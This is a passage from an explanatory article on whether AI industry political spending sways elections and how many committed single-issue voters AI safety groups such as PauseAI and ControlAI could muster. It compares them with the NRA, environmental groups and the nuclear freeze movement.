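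Interest groups can offer politicians money or promise them their members' votes, according to research reviewed by Bouton and colleagues. The NRA is formidable mainly because of its members' votes, whereas the AI networks had only money to offer. Their advertisements mostly avoided mentioning AI, so the voters they persuaded may never have known that AI was the reason for the advertisements. A win produced this way would not have shown public support for the donors' views, and the losses do not prove that voters rejected those views.

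Money can still give donors leverage without changing any votes, because a candidate who fears an $8 million attack may decide to leave AI alone. There was little sign of this by the autumn. Sledge told The Intercept that general election candidates were trying to appear the stronger supporters of AI safety and regulation. That suggests they feared the public more than Leading the Future, though they may vote differently when fewer people are watching.

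Sledge thinks the networks may also spend in safe seats simply to gain a few friends in Congress, since a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill. Angry voters also have a hard time removing an ally in a safe seat. In the studies of senators and governors, politicians changed their behavior to please a committed minority unless they had large majorities.

### How many committed voters AI safety has

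Several groups could in principle supply single-issue voters on AI risk. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. It organizes protests and trains volunteers to lobby legislators. ControlAI helps people write to their representatives about superintelligence. Encode, which high school students started in 2020, campaigns for AI laws. Humans First tries to reach people who are angry about AI's present effects. No one knows how many votes any of these groups could deliver in an American election.

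The best-known figure comes from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. By the end of 2025, more than 100,000 people worldwide had signed its statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The freeze movement had collected a million signatures, according to Langille, and its supporters still found it hard to show that they had changed the result of an election. Signing takes a minute, and many who signed the AI statement cannot vote in the United States.

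Older movements give a rough idea of how many people have been enough to influence politicians. The shares below are of the whole US population at the time, except those for environmental groups, which are of state populations.

| Group | Size | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| NRA members, 2012 | 4 million | about 1.3% |
| Members of three environmental groups, average state, 1987 | varies | about 0.85% |
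| The same groups, lowest state | varies | 0.25% |
| Signers of freeze petitions, by 1984 | 1 million | about 0.4% |
| Members of Facebook groups opposing data centers, 2026 | at least 525,000 | about 0.15% |
| Freeze Voter volunteers, 1984 | 20,000 | about 0.01% |

An AI safety movement would need about 2.9 million American members to match the environmental groups' average in 1987, and more than 850,000 to match even Mississippi's share. No AI safety group is known to be close to that size. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because many people who joined the National Wildlife Federation surely did not base their votes on it, and a smaller but more committed group could have as much influence.

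A smaller group could also matter if its members lived in the right places. A House district has nearly 800,000 people, so 0.25 percent is about 2,000. If all 2,000 voted and a net 60 percent switched from the incumbent to the challenger, the incumbent's margin would shrink by 2,400 votes. That would decide only a very close general election, but it could decide more primaries, especially crowded ones.

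Opponents of data centers come closest to having these numbers. The Facebook figure counts people twice if they belong to two groups, and joining one takes little effort. But opponents have also collected signatures, filled public meetings and won local votes, the kind of action that separated the two sides on gun permits. However, an officeholder can satisfy many of them by moving a data center or lowering power bills, so their commitment does not automatically help people who worry about losing control of AI.

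Supporters of AI safety have one advantage that the freeze movement lacked. Millions of Americans in the 1980s voted for a strong defense and distrusted anyone who seemed soft on Moscow. No comparable group of voters demands that AI companies face fewer rules. Building trades unions defend data centers because of the construction jobs, but they have no obvious reason to oppose safety tests for AI models. The organized opposition to AI regulation consists mostly of companies and wealthy donors. In Bouton and colleagues' terms, the issue resembles environmental policy, which had a committed minority on one side and almost nobody on the other. A fairly small number of voters could therefore decide a close race, if politicians knew they existed.
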